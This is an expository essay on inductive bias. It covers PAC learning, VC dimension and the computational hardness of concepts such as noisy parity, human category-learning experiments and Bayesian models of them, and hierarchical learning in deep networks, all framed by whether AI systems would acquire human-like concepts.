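# Inductive Biases, the Learnability of Human-like Concepts, and AI Alignment

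## Inductive bias and the cost of learning a concept

An inductive bias is what makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Every learner needs one, including children, statistical procedures and neural networks. A child hears the word "dog" a few times, with a few animals in view, and then applies it correctly to thousands of others, although the same examples also fit "brown animal", "animal near a lead" and many stranger rules. Philosophers call this gap between examples and conclusion the problem of induction. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied it mathematically in a field called computational learning theory, working out how many examples and computing steps a learner needs to learn a given kind of concept. A concept here is any rule or variable that sorts or summarises situations, such as "dog", "most" or "temperature".

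Concept learning matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because people state their goals in human concepts. An instruction to harm nobody constrains a system only as far as its concept of harm matches the speaker's. Some researchers expect a match. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, for instance, is that a wide range of minds converge on the same summaries of the world, including most everyday human concepts. How plausible this is depends partly on what makes human concepts learnable, and on whether another learner with limited data and computing time would have to arrive at the same ones.

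### Why examples never settle a concept

Every emerald examined so far is green. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a rival predicate, "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for emeralds first examined after *t*. "Grue" looks contrived to English speakers because they have to mention a time to define it. A speaker raised on "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to mention *t* to define "green". Because the evidence fits both hypotheses, the preference for "green" comes from the learner.

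David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 makes the same point mathematically. Suppose that 20 yes/no attributes describe each object, which gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, and that a learner has seen the correct labels of 1,000 of them. Of all the yes/no functions that agree with those labels, exactly half output "yes" on any given unseen input. Averaged evenly over all functions, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen inputs right, the same as flipping a coin. This result depends on weighting all functions equally, and nobody has reason to think the world's regularities are distributed that way. Learning is therefore still possible under the theorem, but only with a bias.

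### How many examples a concept costs

Learning theory represents the bias as a hypothesis class, the set $H$ of candidate concepts that a learner can output. The usual standard of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, explained in *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023). An unknown distribution $D$ generates inputs independently, and an unknown concept from $H$ labels them. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from $D$. The class is PAC learnable if some learner reaches error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every concept in the class and every $D$, from a number of examples that grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

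For a finite class the number of examples takes four lines to derive. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

- A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$.
- It agrees with $m$ independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
- The class has at most $|H|$ bad members, so the chance that any of them survives all $m$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
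- Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives $m \ge (\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

With that many examples, any learner that outputs a member of $H$ consistent with the data meets the PAC standard.

A conjunction of the 20 attributes is a rule such as "has fur and barks and does not lay eggs". Each attribute is required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are $3^{20}$ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the natural logarithm of that number is 21.97 and the confidence term is 3.00, which gives $(21.97 + 3.00)/0.05$, or about 500 examples. This is enough to pick a good rule from billions because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the class size, not with the size itself.

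Without the bias, the learner must consider every Boolean function of the 20 attributes. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ of these, and the formula gives a sample size of about 14.5 million, some fourteen times the number of possible inputs, so it is useless as a guarantee. The formula is loose here, but a tighter calculation still gives a sample size larger than the number of inputs. If all inputs are equally likely and the target is an arbitrary function, the learner can only build a look-up table of the inputs it has seen and guess the rest. Because it cannot generalise, it must see 90% of the inputs before its error falls to 5%, which takes about 2.4 million random draws.

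Counting fails for infinite classes, such as all straight lines that divide a plane, so for these the theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a concept that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is $n+1$ for linear classifiers in $n$ dimensions, $2^n$ for all Boolean functions of $n$ variables, and never more than $\log_2|H|$ for a finite class. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. As Skalse reports, a constant times $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta) + (d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ examples always suffice, and with fewer than $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ any learner that has to meet a high standard of confidence will fail for some concept and distribution. Over Boolean inputs the domain is finite, so every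 class has a finite dimension, and the useful requirement is that $d$ grow only polynomially with the number of attributes.

These two bounds nearly match, and any learner that fits the data attains them. So once the class is fixed, further preferences among its members make no difference to the worst case. Skalse applies this to neural networks, which can express so many functions that their VC bounds require far more data than they need in practice, because the bounds also cover functions that a network could represent but nobody will ask it to learn.

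Description length, the number of bits needed to write a concept down in a fixed language, supplies the missing preferences. If no concept's codeword begins another's, a concept of length $L$ can be given the share $\delta 2^{-L}$ of the permitted failure probability. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, and the derivation above holds with $L\ln 2$ in place of $\ln|H|$. The class may now contain every Boolean function, because the number of examples needed depends on the length of the concept the learner chooses and not on the size of the class. A conjunction over 20 attributes fits in 32 bits and still needs about 500 examples, while an arbitrary function needs a table of about a million bits. People show a preference for short rules, and neural networks have a related bias towards simple functions, so description length is more than a mathematical convenience. But a concept's length depends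 on the language. If "grue" is a basic word, "green" has the longer description, so Goodman's problem returns as the problem of choosing a language.

The PAC guarantee also does not cover Goodman's case, because it applies only to error on the distribution that supplied the examples. If every training example comes from before *t*, "grue" and "green" both have zero error, and a learner that outputs either one has succeeded by definition. A learner can therefore have low error and still have learned a different concept from the one the teacher had in mind, if the two concepts differ only on cases outside the training distribution.

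Whether a concept can be learned also depends on the kind of evidence available. Histories of the field credit PAC learning to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable*, but *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's model was different. Valiant's learner sees only positive examples, may ask whether a chosen input falls under the concept, and must never include anything that does not. This is harder than PAC learning. For example, on an infinite domain, the class made up of "everything" and, for each single item, "everything except that item" has a VC dimension of 1, so a PAC learner needs very few examples. Valiant's learner cannot learn this class, because no finite number of positive examples and questions can rule out an exception among the items it hasn't checked. Much of what a child hears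 about dogs is also positive, so a low VC dimension alone does not determine whether a concept is learnable from the evidence people get.

In another respect, the PAC standard is too strict, because it requires success on every distribution, including those that no feasible process could generate. Blanc, Koch and colleagues, in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, restrict it to distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can sample from, and construct a class with exponential VC dimension that then becomes learnable in polynomial time. The construction uses what they call an evasive set, a huge set of inputs that no small circuit can sample widely from, because the best such a circuit can do is store a few members and repeat them. The class contains every possible labelling of this set, with all inputs outside it labelled "no". It therefore shatters the set, which makes the VC bound exponential.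 Under a samplable distribution, only a few members of the set appear often enough to matter, so a learner can memorise their labels and answer "no" for all other inputs.

So a large VC dimension does not prove that a concept cannot be learned in practice, since natural processes may never produce the shattered set behind it. But this advantage can be fragile. Blanc and colleagues also construct classes for which a modest increase in the size of the circuit that generates the data raises the number of examples needed from polynomial to exponential. Their version for classes of polynomial-size circuits, where the obstacle is computing time rather than data, assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) and that there are evasive sets whose membership is easy to check.

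### Learners that exist and learners that finish

A finite VC dimension guarantees that a good rule for turning examples into hypotheses exists mathematically, but a computer may be unable to carry out that rule, or may need longer than the age of the universe to do so.

Agarwal, Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2020 that the first of these failures can happen. They numbered all proofs and all formulas of arithmetic and built one concept for each pair in which proof $i$ proves formula $j$. The concept answers "yes" on the inputs $2i$ and $2j+1$ and "no" on all others. This class has finite VC dimension, but when the data label $2j+1$ "yes", the best-fitting concept depends on whether formula $j$ has a proof, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula has one. Because the example is contrived, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2025), in *Computable Learning of Natural Hypothesis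 Classes*, asked whether any such example must be. They borrowed a test of naturalness from computability theory. A natural fact should stay true when every computer in the statement gains access to the same oracle, a black box that answers questions no algorithm can, while an artificial fact may depend on how someone numbered the proofs.

If a class is natural by that test and PAC learnable, an algorithm can learn it when either a program can list its members or the class contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, as many geometric classes do. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor find natural PAC learnable classes that meet neither condition and that no algorithm can learn, though people are unlikely to want to learn them. Computability is therefore probably not the bottleneck in learning the concepts people use. The serious obstacles lie in running time, which their theorem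 does not limit.

Conjunctions are easy to learn. The learner begins with the rule that requires every attribute to be both present and absent, deletes each requirement that some positive example violates, and finishes after one pass through the data. Parity looks just as easy. The label is "yes" when an odd number of the attributes in a secret subset are present. With 20 attributes there are $2^{20}$ parities, and by the finite-class bound 338 examples suffice, fewer than the bound gives for conjunctions. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, with one unknown per attribute for whether it belongs to the subset. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves the system in roughly $n^3$ steps.

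If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, elimination fails because adding equations also adds their errors. A sum of $k$ noisy equations is correct with probability $\tfrac12(1+0.8^k)$, which is 0.506 by the time $k$ reaches 20. With 100 attributes and uniformly random inputs, the true subset still disagrees with about 10% of the labels and every other subset with about half, so roughly 1,000 examples are enough to identify it. But there are $2^{100}$ subsets to test. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method, but its running time, $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, is still far from polynomial. Cryptographers are confident enough in the hardness of noisy parity to have built ciphers on it.

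Parity is provably hard for a large family of learners. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model in 1993 to describe learners that never look at single examples. Such a learner specifies a quantity that depends on an input and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over the distribution, accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Many standard methods fit this description, and Kearns showed that all of them can be made to withstand random label noise. Yet parity is hard for them even without noise. On uniformly random inputs, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated, and a query with values between −1 and 1 can correlate by more than $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. For every other parity, the reply may be the same as it would be for random labels. Each such reply therefore eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ of the $2^n$ candidates.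 With 100 attributes and a tolerance of 0.01, that is at most 10,000 of about $10^{30}$ candidates per query, so the learner needs about $10^{26}$ queries.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which uses averages over batches of examples, so the result is a fair guide to what is hard for them to learn. It is not a strict limit when batches are tiny and the arithmetic is very precise.

Real concepts rarely depend on half of all observable attributes. In sparse parity with noise, the secret subset contains only $k$ of the $n$ attributes, with $k$ much smaller than $n$, and some labels are wrong. Exhaustive search now takes about $n^k$ steps, which is feasible for $k = 3$ but not for $k = 10$. With 1,000 attributes and $k = 10$, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ candidate subsets, yet by the finite-class bound about 1,140 examples would be enough if there were no noise. The statistical-query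 argument still applies, with the number of sparse subsets in place of $2^n$. On uniformly random inputs, nine of the ten relevant attributes predict the label no better than none of them, so a learner that improves by small steps gets no signal from finding only some of them.

### The assumptions behind hardness results

The statistical-query bound holds unconditionally because it concerns a restricted kind of learner. Results about all possible learners rest on unproved assumptions, and developments in 2026 gave reason for more caution about accepting those assumptions.

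The weakest of these assumptions is that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check) in polynomial time. It has been neither proved nor refuted. Any proof that a class of polynomial-size circuits is hard to learn needs this assumption because, as Blanc and colleagues recall, every such class is efficiently learnable if it is false. Leonard Pitt and Valiant used it in 1988 to show that no efficient learner can output a good rule of the form "at least one of these three conjunctions holds". The same concepts become easy to learn if the learner may express its answer as a list of three-part conditions that must all hold, so this hardness result depends on the form the answer must take.

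Results showing that a concept is hard to learn in any notation usually come from cryptography. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. No efficient learner could predict these functions, because doing so would distinguish them from random ones. But the existence of one-way functions is an assumption. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that there are basically no problems that anyone has proved to be easy to pose and hard to solve in the way cryptography requires.

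One widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. OpenAI refuted ETH in late October 2026 with a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a second refutation, and both companies backed their results with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) presented a simpler argument.

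Claims that a learning problem takes exponential time "assuming ETH" have therefore lost their support, though they may still be true. Claims that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm are unaffected if they rest on the weaker assumption about NP, because the new running time is far above polynomial. Nothing has changed in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

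By contrast, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared on 6 October 2026, with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than semidefinite programming, a standard method, delivers. Such hardness results matter to learning when no concept in the class fits the data perfectly and the learner must find one that fits nearly as well as possible. The results that used to depend on the conjecture now need only the assumption about NP.

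Learning with errors (LWE), the central lattice problem, is a relative of noisy parity that replaces arithmetic modulo 2 with a larger modulus. Learning theorists have used lattice assumptions to show, for instance, that intersections of many linear classifiers are hard to learn. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly above polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which use the ETH refutation. Anthropic found no better attack of either kind on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards that as meaningful evidence for their security. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also describes generic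 LWE as apparently unbroken. Hardness results for learning that rely on structured lattices therefore need to be re-examined, at least for quantum learners, while the assumption behind those based on unstructured lattices still holds up.

Neither assessment covers noisy parity. The refutation of ETH does not contradict the conjecture that noisy parity is hard, because that conjecture was only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and Blum, Kalai and Wasserman had found an algorithm faster than $2^{cn}$ long before. But the evidence for the conjecture is that attempts to refute it have failed, and ETH once had the same kind of evidence. The statistical-query theorem is a safer basis for calling parity hard to learn, since it needs no conjecture and applies to learners that work from averages.

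## The biases people show when they learn concepts

Psychologists study people's inductive biases by teaching them invented categories, then recording which ones they learn quickly and which new cases they accept as members. By these measures, a machine's bias is human-like to the extent that it learns the same categories quickly and classifies the same new cases as members.

### Six types of category

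In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins worked with objects that vary in three two-valued features, such as black or white, triangular or square, and small or large. Three such features give eight objects, and there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight as members of a category. Most of the 70 differ only in which feature plays which role, and ignoring those differences leaves six types:

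- Type I: black.
- Type II: a black triangle or a white square.
- Type III: black if small, triangular if large.
- Type IV: at least two of black, triangular and small.
- Type V: black, except that among large squares the white one is the member.
- Type VI: exactly one or all three of black, triangular and small.

People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V (about equally hard), and type VI hardest. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird point out in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013) that many later studies have replicated this order.

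Type VI is parity on all three features and type II is parity on two, so in both, no single feature predicts the label. A learner that relied on how well each feature alone predicts the label would find type II harder than type IV, where each feature predicts the label correctly three times out of four. People find type II easier, apparently because they can ignore the third feature. Models that classify objects by overall similarity reproduce the human order only if their attention can shift towards the relevant features.

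In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman proposed a simpler explanation, that categories with higher Boolean complexity are harder to learn. A category's Boolean complexity is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". "Black" has length 1, and "a black triangle or a white square" has length 4. Feldman gave the six types lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches their order of difficulty. In his experiments, 215 people studied a screen of "amoeba" drawings sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, then classified each amoeba from memory. The categories covered all 41 types with three or four features and two to four amoebas in the smaller of the two groups.

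Accuracy fell as formulas got longer, and it was higher when the smaller group was labeled "examples". The second effect may explain why people learn "black and triangular" faster than "black or triangular", although both formulas have length 2. Together, the two effects accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

Later work weakened the case for formula length. Feldman used approximate methods because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) reports that 9 of his 41 formulas were not the shortest. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give corrected lengths of 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10 for the six types. By these lengths, type III should be as easy as type II, but it isn't. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird asked people to describe rules by which three switches controlled a light, only 2%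 of the descriptions were shortest formulas.

For each feature, Vigo's alternative measure takes the share of a category's members that would still belong if only that feature flipped. It squares these shares, adds them and takes the square root to get $r$, then divides the category's size by $1+r$. In type I, the share is 0 for colour and 1 for both shape and size, so $r = \sqrt{2}$ and the score is $4/(1+\sqrt{2})$, or 1.66. Types II to VI score 2.00, 2.14, 2.14, 2.34 and 4.00, which is close to the human order. Yet on Feldman's wider data, this measure explains only about 42% of the variation. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's measure, the number of separate cases a person must keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features, explains 57%.

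People find compressible categories easier to learn, but no one has found the exact measure of compression. The pattern also extends beyond logical rules. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found that description length gave a good account of how well people learned a wide range of regular and irregular categories in two dimensions.

### Similarity and convex regions

Many everyday categories have no sharp rule, and psychologists usually start from similarity when they study them. They place stimuli in a "psychological space", where stimuli that people find more similar are closer together. Shepard argued in 1987 that the chance of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in this space.

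The law follows from uncertainty about how far a category extends. Suppose a learner knows that one stimulus has some property, and that the stimuli with this property fill an interval of unknown position and length. If the length is $s$, the interval also contains a second stimulus at distance $d$ with probability $1 - d/s$, or zero if $d$ exceeds $s$. The learner averages this probability over the possible lengths. If the lengths follow the distribution $(s/\sigma^2)e^{-s/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets the typical length, the average is exactly $e^{-d/\sigma}$. Shepard showed that many other distributions give nearly the same curve.

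Peter Gärdenfors used the same kind of space to define natural concepts in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He proposed that a natural property is a convex region, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in it. For example, every shade between two shades of green should also be green. "Grue" is not convex in a space with one axis for hue and one for time, because some of the points between an early green and a late blue are neither early green nor late blue. But convexity depends on the axes, and in a space with a grue–bleen axis, "grue" would be convex instead of "green".

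Convexity alone also doesn't make concepts easy to learn. For any labelling of points on a circle, a polygon with its corners at the "yes" points leaves out all the others. Convex regions can therefore shatter arbitrarily large sets, so their VC dimension is infinite. Gärdenfors gets a stronger bias by adding prototypes. If each concept has one typical example and people assign every object to the concept with the nearest example, the regions are convex, and the learner only has to store one point per concept.

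People do not always find convex categories easier to learn. A flat surface can separate the members of type IV from the non-members, which puts each group in its own convex region. No flat surface does this for type II, yet people learn type II faster. In 1981, Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel found a similar advantage for a non-separable category with four features. These categories were artificial and had two-valued features. Gärdenfors's proposal concerns natural concepts, so linguists' studies of convexity in word meanings test it more fairly.

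### The number game

Bayesian models produce both rule-based and similarity-based generalization from the same calculation. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Joshua Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers between 1 and 100 that satisfied a hidden rule and asked how likely 30 other numbers were to satisfy it. After the single example 16, their answers were vague, though they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

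The model starts with a prior $p(h)$, the plausibility of each hypothesis $h$ before any examples. Tenenbaum used 5,083 hypotheses. He split the prior probability equally between mathematical properties, such as "even" or "multiple of ten", and intervals, such as "between 16 and 23", and favored intervals of medium length.

Next comes the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if $h$ is true. If someone draws the examples at random from the category, each member of a category with $|h|$ members has probability $1/|h|$. For $n$ examples the likelihood is $1/|h|^n$, or zero if any example falls outside $h$. This is the size principle: small categories that fit the examples beat large ones, by a margin that grows exponentially with the number of examples. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior,

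$$p(h \mid X) \propto \frac{p(h)}{|h|^n},$$

where $X$ stands for the examples. Finally, the model estimates the chance that a new number belongs by adding up the posterior probabilities of all hypotheses that contain it.

Suppose a learner sees random examples of a number concept and considers only two hypotheses, "powers of two" and "even numbers", with equal priors. There are six powers of two up to 100 and fifty even numbers, so the example 16 has a likelihood of 1/6 under the first hypothesis and 1/50 under the second. This gives "powers of two" a posterior of 0.893, which rises to 0.986 after a second power of two, 0.998 after a third and 0.9998 after a fourth. The probability that 24 belongs to the concept, which equals the posterior of "even numbers", falls from 0.107 to 0.0002. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, puts the likelihood ratio after four examples at almost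 5,000 to 1 and explains it as a suspicious coincidence, since four random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two.

"Powers of two except 32" fits even better, because it has only five members. After four examples its likelihood is $(6/5)^4$, or 2.07, times that of "powers of two", so only the prior can count against it. If its prior is 100 times lower, "powers of two" is still about 48 times more probable. The version without 32 would become the more probable one only after 26 examples without a 32.

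The size principle also explains how people can learn from positive examples alone, since the absence of some members from the examples counts as evidence. This depends on how the examples arise. If someone picks numbers at random and then labels them, all hypotheses that fit the labels have the same likelihood. Murphy gives an example with three equally weighted hypotheses: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers. Without the size principle, the number 87 keeps a one-in-three chance of belonging to the concept, however many powers of two the learner sees.

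Tenenbaum's full model explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle and 47% for a version that always chose the smallest fitting category. In a second experiment, people heard a new word for one toy or for three. They restricted the word to Dalmatians after seeing three Dalmatians and extended it to dogs in general after seeing three different dogs, as the model predicted. However, the sample of eight people was small. Tenenbaum also built the hypotheses for the word experiment from people's own similarity judgements, so the fits are better evidence for how people weigh hypotheses than for where the hypotheses come from. Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths (2001) later extended Shepard's analysis in the same way, from intervals to hypotheses of any structure.

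Language-of-thought models provide hypotheses by assuming that people build concepts from mental symbols, much as a programmer builds programs. In the "Rational Rules" model of Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), a grammar generates logical formulas through a series of random choices. A formula's prior is the product of the probabilities of those choices, so longer formulas usually have lower priors. The model also allows for occasional mislabelled examples, so it can prefer a short rule that misclassifies an example to a long rule that fits perfectly.

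### Putting human biases into machines

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to give machines these biases. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) sampled 10,000 concepts from the Rational Rules prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning tasks so that it can learn the next one from a few examples. In one test, people and networks saw labels for nine of 16 objects and then classified all 16. The meta-trained network's answers explained 95% of the variation in people's answers. Without meta-learning, the same network gave every object a probability of 0.52 and explained none of the variation.

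The prepared network also had difficulty with the six types in roughly the same order as people, and it learned Medin and Schwanenflugel's non-separable category more easily, as people do. It did worse on a long rule that was rare in its training, explaining 56% of the variation in people's final answers, compared with 95% for Rational Rules. The network had therefore learned the prior well only where it had many training samples.

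*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) represents hypotheses in English. A language model proposes descriptions that might fit the examples, and a second model translates each description into a short program that checks it against the examples. Bayes' rule then weighs the descriptions, using a prior fitted to human judgements. On 112 logical concepts that 1,596 people had tried to learn, this method explained 81% of the variation in responses not used in the fitting, with 100 proposals for each batch of examples. That was somewhat better than a logical language-of-thought model that made about a billion proposals in total, and much better than GPT-4 on its own. The fitted prior was essential to this result.

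A third approach changes what a network must predict during training. Kumar, Correa and colleagues, in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022), asked people to fill in hidden tiles on 4×4 boards so that each board followed "a very simple rule". They also had a network generate control boards with similar statistics but no such rules. The task was to uncover all the red tiles on a board and as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human-made boards, but an agent trained only on those boards did better on the controls.

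Kumar and colleagues then trained agents to also predict an encoding of a description of each board. Agents trained with descriptions that people had written, such as "like an uneven U shape", did better on the human-made boards than on the controls, as people do. Agents trained with automatically generated lists of tile coordinates still did better on the controls. Training with programs that draw the boards had the human-like effect if the programs could reuse learned subroutines, but not clearly if they used only basic moves. The descriptions therefore had to contain useful abstractions, not just extra information about the boards.

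In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) tested how people learn concepts made of parts. People saw one to six "alien figures", each built from up to three shapes, and judged which other figures belonged to the same kind. A Bayesian model that searches for programs to generate the figures had an average correlation of 0.901 with people's judgements. The correlation dropped to 0.835 when the programs could not use variables, which they need to express "any part, twice". A model that compared image features from a neural network reached 0.577.

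People also strongly preferred to accept rotated copies of a figure, even when all the examples had the same orientation. The size principle does not explain this preference. There are four orientations, so under that principle each such example should multiply the odds of an orientation-specific category by about four. Either people's prior against such categories is very strong, or they do not treat the examples as independent random draws.

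GPT-4 and the image network in these comparisons are old systems, so their low scores are a poor guide to how well models of late 2026 would do. The comparisons between versions of the same system, with and without a given prior or kind of description, are more lasting evidence about the biases.

### Simplicity depends on the primitives

Which of two rules is shorter depends on the primitives, the basic terms that need no further definition, as with "green" and "grue". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to allow "and", "or" and "not" but leave out "or else", which means "one or the other but not both". Adding it cuts the description of type VI, the hardest type, from ten feature mentions to three, fewer than the easier types III and IV, which still need four and five.

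A theorem about general-purpose programming languages limits this problem. Changing the language changes the length of anything's shortest description by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for large bodies of data, but when the formulas for two categories differ by only a few symbols, it can change which category has the shorter description.

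The dependence can also be useful. Different primitives predict different learning curves, so researchers can infer the primitives from the curves. Steven Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman did this in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). A rich set of logical connectives fit their data better than a minimal one, and the data also supported including quantifiers over objects, such as "all" and "some". Zhou and colleagues similarly estimated how readily people use each part of their grammar, and put the probability that a concept ignores rotation at 0.999.

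Such methods can only choose among primitives the researchers thought to include. Ellis tested 16 new participants on "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", and they learned both within a few batches of examples. The logical model Ellis used for comparison had 28 primitives, chosen for the original 112 concepts, and could not express either rule.

People may also learn some of their primitives from experience. Kumar and colleagues compared the length of people's descriptions of the boards with the length of the programs that draw them. The two were correlated when the programs could use subroutines learned from other boards ($R = 0.18$), but not when they had only the basic moves ($R = 0.02$). The first correlation is weak, but it fits the idea that people find a concept simple partly because they have already learned its parts.

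## Hierarchical concepts and deep networks

Machines can also learn a concept more easily once they have learned its parts. In a photograph, edges form eyes and mouths, which form a face. A learner that already detects eyes and mouths needs only a short rule for "face", whereas one that learns "face" directly from the image has to find a rule over thousands of pixels.

Parity shows how much the levels can shrink the search. Suppose a concept is the parity of eight attributes out of 100. As with any sparse parity, finding only some of the attributes gives no signal, and there are about 186 billion sets of eight to search. Now suppose the learner also gets labels for the parities of the four pairs that make up the eight, and of the two groups of four that those pairs make up. Each of the seven parities, including the concept itself, then combines only two things the learner can already compute,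 so it can find all seven by testing fewer than 40,000 pairs.

Usually nobody labels every part. A learner can still find the parts if they leave statistical traces in the final label.

Networks with many layers seem well suited to hierarchical concepts. Each layer computes simple functions of the previous layer's outputs, so one layer could detect edges, the next eyes and mouths, and a later one faces. Extra layers can also make a network far smaller. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) studies networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For every fixed depth of two or more, he constructs functions of $d$ inputs for which one additional layer cuts the required width (the number of units per layer) from exponential in $d$ to about $d^4$. The construction uses inputs exponentially far from the origin, so the reduction may not carry over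 to ordinary data.

Even when a compact network exists, training may fail to find it. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that every efficiently computable function breaks down into small steps and therefore has a compact deep representation. Yet if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn all such functions from inputs and outputs alone. A hierarchy makes a concept easy to learn only if the learner can find the lower levels first.

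### The Random Hierarchy Model

To measure how many examples this takes, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model. It generates each input from its label, from the top down:

- The label is one of $n_c$ classes.
- A production rule replaces the label with a sequence of $s$ symbols. Each label has $m$ such rules, and the model picks one at random.
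- Each of these symbols also has $m$ rules, which replace it with $s$ symbols of the level below.
- After $L$ levels, the input is a string of $d = s^L$ symbols. The learner sees only this string and the label.

The number $s$ is the branching factor. The $m$ sequences that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, much as several arrangements of edges can all depict an eye. Swapping one synonym for another never changes the label. The rules are random but stay fixed for the whole task. They must also be non-ambiguous, meaning no sequence can come from two different symbols. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore work out the label by replacing each sequence with its symbol, level by level.

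If $m = 4$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, with four classes and four symbols at each level, inputs are eight symbols long and all 65,536 ($4^8$) strings are possible. Each level has 16 pairs of symbols, four for each symbol of the level above. Three tables with 16 entries each therefore describe the whole concept, whereas a learner that ignores the levels needs one table with 65,536 entries.

Cagnetta and colleagues concluded from experiments and a heuristic argument that the number of examples needed grows as $m^L$ for deep networks and as $m^{s^L}$ for shallow ones. In the example, these are 64 and 65,536, and a fourth level would raise them to 256 and 4.3 billion. In terms of the input length $d$, the number grows as $d^{\ln m/\ln s}$ for the deep network, which is $d^2$ in the example, and as $4^d$ for the shallow one. These growth rates leave out factors such as the number of classes.

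In the experiments, two-layer networks learned the task only when the training set contained a substantial share of all possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the input. With $L+1$ layers, these networks reached less than a tenth of the error of random guessing after about $n_c m^L$ examples, regardless of the number of symbols. Deep networks without the convolutional structure gave similar results.

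But depth alone was not enough. In "lazy" training, a network's internal features hardly change from their random starting values. Deep networks trained this way needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

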